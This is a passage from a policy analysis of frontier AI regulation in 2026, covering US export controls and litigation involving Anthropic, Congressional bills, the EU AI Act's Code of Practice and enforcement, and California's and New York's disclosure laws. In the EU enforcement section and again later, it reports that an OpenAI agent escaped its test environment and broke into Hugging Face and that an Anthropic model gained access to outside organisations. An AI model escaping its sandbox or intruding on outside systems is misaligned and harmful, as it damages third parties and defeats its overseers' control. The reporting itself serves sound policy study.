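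Transformer supports government power to stop dangerous releases but calls the June action the "worst version" of such a system. Officials acted without an agreed threshold or a formal test, and after customers had started to depend on the models. Anthropic, which lost the most from the decision, also argues that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way.

Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" warns less about what the government does to big companies than about what the two might do together. Leading developers have invested billions and would like protection from new competitors. If they help decide who counts as a trusted partner, a safety review could entrench their position. The essay notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners. However, the essay was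 written before 12 June and pictured an administration working comfortably with the leading developers. Anthropic's three weeks without its best models suggest a less comfortable relationship.

Others think Trump's order was right about what to test but wrong to leave testing optional. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map* argues that cybersecurity is a good place to start because its tests have fairly objective results. A model either exploits a real vulnerability or it doesn't, whereas tests for help with biological weapons are more contested. It also argues that a voluntary system misses the developers that most need checking, such as those that are reckless or stop cooperating when a review becomes inconvenient. OpenAI has moved towards this position. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should make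 such decisions alone.

This argument is persuasive about who should have to take the test, but it makes testing sound easier than it is. British testers found that a model's score depends partly on how much computing power they allow it, so a model that scores poorly may still be dangerous. A mandatory system would have to specify how hard testers should try, and somebody would need to update that standard as models and tools improve.

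Some critics oppose any system of government approval. A drug has a fixed formula, whereas a model's behaviour depends on later training, the tools it can use and the people using it, so approval before release is less conclusive than it would be for a medicine. Approval would also delay releases. The 90-day period in the withdrawn draft would take up between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models had over open ones in British tests, and a 30-day period would take up between a seventh and a quarter. Delay also hurts defenders when they have to wait for a model that could find the flaws in their own systems.

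The Commerce Department's actions in June relied on powers that predate the voluntary order, and it could have acted the same way if Trump had signed nothing. The events therefore give less support than they appear to for some opponents' prediction that even a voluntary order would create the system needed for licensing. Rejecting a formal review would not have protected Anthropic, because officials would still have had export controls, which they can impose without explaining them in public.

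### What a developer could contest in court

The government relied on something different at each step, and this determines what a developer could challenge.

| Step | Legal basis | What a developer could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic across the government | No apparent statute | Agencies' actions carrying it out; Anthropic won on constitutional grounds against every agency that had acted on the ban |
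| Supply chain designation under section 3252 | A statute on sensitive military systems | Whether the company fits the definition, and the reasons given; Anthropic won |
| Supply chain designation under the 2018 act | A statute on federal purchasing | The same points; Anthropic lost, and has asked for a rehearing |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over agencies | Very little, because it requires nothing of developers |
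| Export controls of 12 June | Export control law; the order is unpublished | Mainly whether the department broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None needed for a request | Only whether officials coerced the company |
| Framework of August | The executive order and companies' consent | Unclear while the text is secret |

The government-wide ban was the weakest step legally. Analysis in Lawfare found that the 2018 act could have supported one, but only if the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence had issued their own exclusion orders after giving Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. Agencies had instead acted on a social media post by the president. Lin nevertheless rejected Anthropic's broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked every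 possible source of authority. Anthropic also lost its claim that five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had imposed sanctions without legal authority, because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions. It still won its free speech and due process claims against those five.

Her ruling suggests what evidence another developer would need to win. Anthropic could point to public insults from the president and the defense secretary, a justification dated after the announcement it was meant to support, and a friendly email from the official who had called the company hostile. Another developer is unlikely to have such helpful evidence. A more careful administration could follow the required procedure and say little in public, which would give it a much better chance of winning.

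Export controls would be harder to challenge. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts reject agency decisions that lack a sensible explanation, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from such review. A developer could still argue that officials had retaliated against its speech, or that the department had used the law for a purpose it plainly does not allow. Judges would have to weigh either argument against a claim of national security, and the Washington appeals court has shown that they may defer heavily to such claims.

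A three-week restriction can end before a judge decides whether it was legal, so time matters as much as the law. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon's measures in a little over two weeks, about as long as the June restriction lasted, and the appeals court took 200 days to rule. Just Security's chokepoint essay predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible statute behind it. That may be true of a formal system, which gives a company something to sue over. In June there was one short restriction and one request, and the models became available again without a court ruling on either.

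Suing could also damage a developer's relationship with the government, which is a large customer, controls exports and will review future models, even if the developer won. OpenAI would have an especially weak case over GPT-5.6 because it agreed to the delay and said publicly that it was working with the government. The lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of whether developers think the process is lawful.

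Section 5 of the executive order also prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 50 days instead of 30, or leaked its details to a rival, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to rely on a contract or another law, such as trade secrets law. A statute could give developers firm deadlines and a right of appeal, so they have a reason to prefer mandatory rules to a voluntary process.

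### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would put some of this into law. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security tests for frontier models. The service advised Congress to consider whether voluntary cooperation is still enough and how the June action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

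The Center for American Progress also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problem. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to conditions. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These conditions should apply whichever law the president uses. Otherwise, an administration could avoid them by returning to export controls.

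None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January, which improves the prospects for some legislation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas may produce results sooner than bills, because a committee can demand the unpublished framework and the June export order without the president's agreement. The administration could resist, particularly over classified material, but would find it harder to stay silent.

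Passing a law will be more difficult. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI rules, which could hold up a bill on model reviews even if both parties wanted one.

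## How does the European Union write safety rules with the companies it regulates?

The European Union's rules for frontier models are public, unlike the American review framework. The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets broad duties for developers, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Under this form of co-regulation, developers helped shape the Code and can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the Act either way.

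### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company is based elsewhere. Each company must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that Belfield called the emerging standard. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. Officials should therefore hear about a powerful model before its release. Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to:

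- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The article takes up less than a page and doesn't specify how much risk is too much, how thoroughly a developer should test, or who else should look at the results. The Code is meant to supply those details.

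### Drafting the Code

The Commission had 13 independent experts draft the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and management inside companies. The nine leaders of those three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter together. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on safeguards.

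Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. Participants commented on each draft in writing and in meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave them until 30 March to respond, less than three weeks after it came out. Even so, the experts missed the Act's 2 May deadline by ten weeks, and developers got the final text about three weeks before their duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

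Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission explained that developers were the ones who would have to follow the Code, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that the workshops gave the companies privileged access while campaigners had far less chance to speak.

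### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. The company begins by writing a safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model it then works through six steps:

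1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.
2. **Set acceptance levels.** The company defines measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and decides which are unacceptable. It leaves a safety margin because tests can be wrong.
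3. **Test the model.** The tests must be rigorous enough to bring out its real abilities, including what it can do with tools or without safeguards.
4. **Reduce the risks.** The company adds safeguards against misuse and theft. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not go ahead, which can mean delaying a release or withdrawing a model.
5. **Allow external evaluation.** Independent evaluators examine the model before release, with two exceptions. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified.
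6. **Report to the AI Office.** The company sends a report explaining its tests, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It later updates the report and reports serious incidents by set deadlines.

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to break into a company's network on its own would be unacceptable without safeguards. In tests, its new model succeeds in one out of ten attempts. The developer adds filters that block requests for such attacks and monitors accounts for misuse. An outside evaluator then tries to get around these safeguards. If the evaluator succeeds easily, the developer has to improve them or hold the model back. Otherwise, the developer writes up the evidence and can release the model.

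The AI Office doesn't approve the release, so this is not licensing. The company chooses its own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments, but it has to defend them to a regulator, which none of the Seoul signatories had to do.

### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Many of the others are small. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

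xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions "over-reach". It must show in some other way that it meets its duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still applies to Meta, which has to prove its compliance by other means.

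Signing the Code is optional but has practical benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, so a signatory knows roughly what officials will ask for. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It has warned that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

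Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Such regular contact can lead to regulatory capture. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes both campaigners and businesses, provides some counterweight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected one co-chair from each group in November 2026.

### Did companies weaken the Code, or does it go too far?

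Campaigners said that lobbying had weakened the Code, while Meta said that the Code went beyond what the law requires. The drafts contain some evidence for both claims.

The best evidence that the Code was diluted is its treatment of discrimination. The second draft put large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final text partly reversed this by requiring signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it did not return discrimination to the core list. The safety part also shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final text, but much of the reduction came from merging commitments, so the count is a poor measure of how demanding the Code is.

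The requirement for external evaluation suggests that companies did not control the drafting, because it is one of the first things they would have removed. Article 55 does not expressly require developers to let outsiders test their models, and companies objected to mandatory outside testing while the drafts were circulating. The final text kept the requirement, although its exceptions leave some room to avoid it.

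It is much harder to show why any particular passage changed. The chairs heard from more than 1,000 participants, so a change that suited Google may have had other supporters. Some academics and smaller companies, for example, also wanted a shorter and clearer text. The workshops gave developers a better opportunity to persuade the chairs, but nobody can tell from the drafts alone how often they succeeded.

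Meta is right that the Code contains obligations that the Act does not spell out. The Code's safety chapter is about 40 pages long, while Article 55 of the Act is less than a page. But legislators intended this. Article 56 requires the drafters to cover the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them, which would be impossible without adding detail. A company that thinks the Code goes too far can also propose another way to comply. The objection would be stronger if the AI Office came to treat the Code as the only acceptable method, because an optional text that legislators never voted on would then work like a law. Meta's case will be a good test of whether the AI Office does this.

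### What the AI Office can do

For the first year, developers had duties but faced no fines. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce risks. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, or about eleven days of sales. If the Office catches one violation in four, the expected fine is €300 million, which deters only violations worth less than that to the company. Withdrawal is a much bigger threat, since losing the European market for a few months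 could cost far more.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials strong powers of access. They can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging so it can't watch their tests. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. UK AISI and the US testing centre have none of these powers.

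The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens a formal case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market. Washington took a similar step against Anthropic in June, but the EU has published its conditions in advance. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

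The EU AI Office has few staff for the powers it holds. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no enforcement duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

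The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its members include Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped write the safety chapter. They know what the text was meant to achieve but may be slow to see its faults.

### The amendments of 2026

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mostly delayed other parts of the law. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026 the amended Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people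 without their consent.

The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Office's power to enforce them. The Office is now also responsible for supervising many AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The added work could stretch its small staff further.

### The first requests

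On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

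These requests are an early step in an escalating enforcement process, much like the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers got no request because officials had already been in close contact with them for months.

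Then the Office turned to the summer's hacking incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission's tone hardened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models.

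Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

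A case could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, since it says developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The Commission's position would be stronger if the models involved were already on sale in Europe, but in September it declined to say which versions were available there.

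The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but much less when a model under test attacks a real company, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover some of the most worrying incidents of 2026, and only legislators could change that.

Enforcement also carries a political risk, because almost every developer the Office most needs to watch is American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

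### Has the EU seen the strongest American models?

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 2026 and had earlier received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA is separate from the AI Office. It can advise the Commission on cyber risks but does not enforce the AI Act, and a cyber test would reveal little about the risks of biological weapons or manipulation.

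The access also came through negotiation. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission has not announced that the AI Office has examined either model or used its legal power to demand access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary from August. Officials may have preferred to ask first or thought that the threat of a formal demand was enough, but neither explanation would show what happens when a company refuses.

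The US government could be a bigger obstacle than the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the June export order cut ENISA off from Mythos. If the Office demanded a model's weights while American law forbade their export, the developer could not obey both. It might then withdraw the model from Europe. That would end the conflict, but European officials would know less about a model that could still be used to attack European systems.

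### Has the Code changed what developers do?

The evidence so far is thin, and the most suggestive example is xAI. The company had promised a safety framework in Seoul and published it six months late, in the month the Act's duties began and just after agreeing to sign the safety chapter. The timing suggests that the law got xAI to publish when its voluntary promise had not, but the company had also been under public criticism for months.

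OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. This is a clearer effect of the law, since OpenAI would otherwise have had no duty to notify European officials. The October requests did more, because the Office could ask both companies for more than they had already decided to share and get a reply. A voluntary testing institute could only have asked again. The replies aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how much they added.

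The Act evidently did not change some companies' behaviour during the year when it carried no fines. Many developers published only brief summaries of their training data, or none, even though the Act required them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Signing the Code also did not prevent Anthropic from abandoning its promise of a unilateral pause, which it did in February 2026. The two companies whose agents broke into other organisations that summer had both signed the Code in full.

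The effect of signing the Code is hard to separate from the effect of the law. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed, and Meta, the main exception, has the same legal duties. Several developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and American state laws now require some of the same documents. A fairer test would compare how the signatories' evaluations and safeguards changed after August 2026 with how Meta's changed over the same period, using records that only the AI Office can demand.

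Even those records would come mostly from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop ways to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used to train a model and how the model scored in its tests.

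## What must AI companies disclose by law, and what does the public learn?

American states rely on developers' own statements even more than the EU does. No federal law specifically requires developers to publish safety information about frontier models. California has required this since January 2026, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

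California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for later laws.

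### Three audiences for disclosure

A company can disclose information to the public, to a regulator or to an auditor, with different results.

| Audience | What disclosure can achieve | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Customers, researchers, journalists and rivals can compare a company's conduct with its promises | It has to leave out dangerous details, and readers can't check the underlying records |
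| A regulator | Officials can see confidential material and impose penalties | The public has to trust officials to understand the material and act on it |
| An auditor | Experts can compare the company's claims with its records and question its staff | Outsiders learn nothing unless the auditor reports to them, and the company usually pays |

The usual reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping methods of attack from criminals, apply mainly to public disclosure. Giving a report to a regulator that keeps it confidential creates much less risk, and an auditor needs to see the sensitive details.

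Suppose testers find 40 prompts that defeat a safeguard. The company could show all 40 to its auditor, tell the regulator how serious the weakness was and how long the repair took, and tell the public that the safeguard failed and now works better.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The main duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent billions on training but had little revenue would have only the lighter duties.

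Every covered company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their safety framework.

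Large developers must also publish that framework and follow it. It must describe their approach to ten matters, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore still weaken a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause unilaterally, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons in time.

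The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition does not cover discrimination, or bad medical advice that harms people one at a time.

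Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Instead, large developers send summaries of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can read how a company says it manages its internal models but not what it found about their risks.

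SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to anyone.

Only the attorney general can sue a large developer, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty does not apply to smaller developers, even though they have some of the same duties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's sales. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but if the chance of being caught is one in four, the expected penalty for each is at most $250,000, far less than a developer might gain by launching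 ahead of a rival.

Under SB 53, breaking a published safety framework is now itself a violation, so promises that companies once made voluntarily have legal force. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises too vaguely for anyone to prove they broke them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53's safety and liability provisions before it passed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident in 2026, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake.

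### A transparency report, item by item

Suppose a large developer wants to tell the public as little as possible about a new model. Its report might contain entries like these:

| What SB 53 requires | What the developer could write | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | The model is for general assistance and programming. Users may not make weapons with it. | What people really use it for |
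| Summary of risk assessments | We tested for help with biological weapons and for autonomous cyberattacks. | Which tests the company ran, for how long and with how much computing power |
| Summary of results | The model stayed below our thresholds. | Its scores, and how close it came |
| Role of outside evaluators | None took part. | Whether an independent expert would agree |
| Other steps under the framework | Our safety committee approved the release. | Whether anybody on the committee objected |

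SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries it requires, though the attorney general might argue that a very thin one doesn't count as a summary. A company must explain its approach to outside evaluators and how far they were involved, but it doesn't have to use any. The leading developers generally publish much more than the law requires, partly because they already did so before the law, so the legal minimum matters most for a company that would prefer to publish nothing.

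The report doesn't have to state how much computing power went into the model, even though that figure determines whether the law applies. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a company that publishes no report is breaking the law or is below the threshold. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

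SB 53 is much clearer about timing than the Seoul commitments were. It has no exception for experimental public releases, so Google would have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by launch day if the law had been in force in 2025 and the model was above the threshold. The law also counts giving a model to selected customers as a release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that starts with a small group of partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, may therefore have to publish its report before the general public can use the model.

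It can be hard to decide whether a company has followed its own framework. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

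The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published the framework and a report on the model. But the group couldn't examine the evidence behind OpenAI's view that the model lacked such autonomy, and it had no right to sue the company for a penalty. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, saying that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now have similar publication duties, and the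 main duties in both apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
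| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Broad |

The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A company that fails to file a required disclosure statement with the state faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford that, though it would also risk a public dispute with the regulator.

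MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see an unredacted copy of each company's safety plan. Under the final version, a new office oversees the law and receives the companies' reports. Davis Polk explains that the office and the attorney general will each enforce some of the duties. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the Act.

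The new office's power to write rules may be the most important difference. If companies publish reports as thin as the one in the example, New York may be able to specify what a useful summary contains without waiting for a new law. That depends on how the office interprets its powers and whether it can hire people who understand the tests. A financial regulator has long examined confidential company records but has little experience judging whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid.

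### How much do companies publish, and does it change their behaviour?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers a much wider range of information than the state laws. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built a model, what it can do, and how people use it after release. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough.

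The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

These averages exaggerate the changes. The researchers gathered the information themselves in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024, which made a high score easier to get. In 2025 they added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, some companies disclosed information for the first time in response to the 2024 exercise, so public scoring can make companies more open. The low scores in 2025 suggest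 that public scoring alone isn't enough to keep them open.

The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show what the law has achieved. A later edition might not show much either, because SB 53 requires companies to disclose little about the topics on which they scored worst. For example, a developer could fully comply without publishing anything about where its training data came from.

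Disclosing more doesn't necessarily make companies behave better. Mandatory reports on toxic emissions may have pushed American chemical companies to pollute less, but those reports listed how many pounds of specific chemicals each factory released, so campaigners could rank factories and see which ones improved. A statement that an AI model stayed below its developer's own threshold doesn't allow such comparisons.

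Disclosure requirements can affect a company before anyone outside reads what it discloses. Employees documenting how they tested a model may notice that they skipped a test, and executives may hesitate to sign a report that a whistleblower could contradict. SB 53 strengthens this effect by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

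Nobody has yet shown that this happens at AI companies. SB 53 was in force throughout the summer of 2026, when models from leading developers broke into outside systems during tests, so published frameworks evidently did not prevent serious failures. But without the law there might have been more failures, or outsiders might have had less to compare them with. Researchers could compare companies just above and below the $500 million threshold before and after January 2026, but there are too few companies near it for a convincing result. It would be more practical to check whether each developer ran more tests or used more outside evaluators after the law took effect.

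### The federal attempt to override state laws

The future of these laws depends partly on Congress, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. This is called preemption. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

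President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

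The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, which is why this one relies on lawsuits and money. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the law before, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

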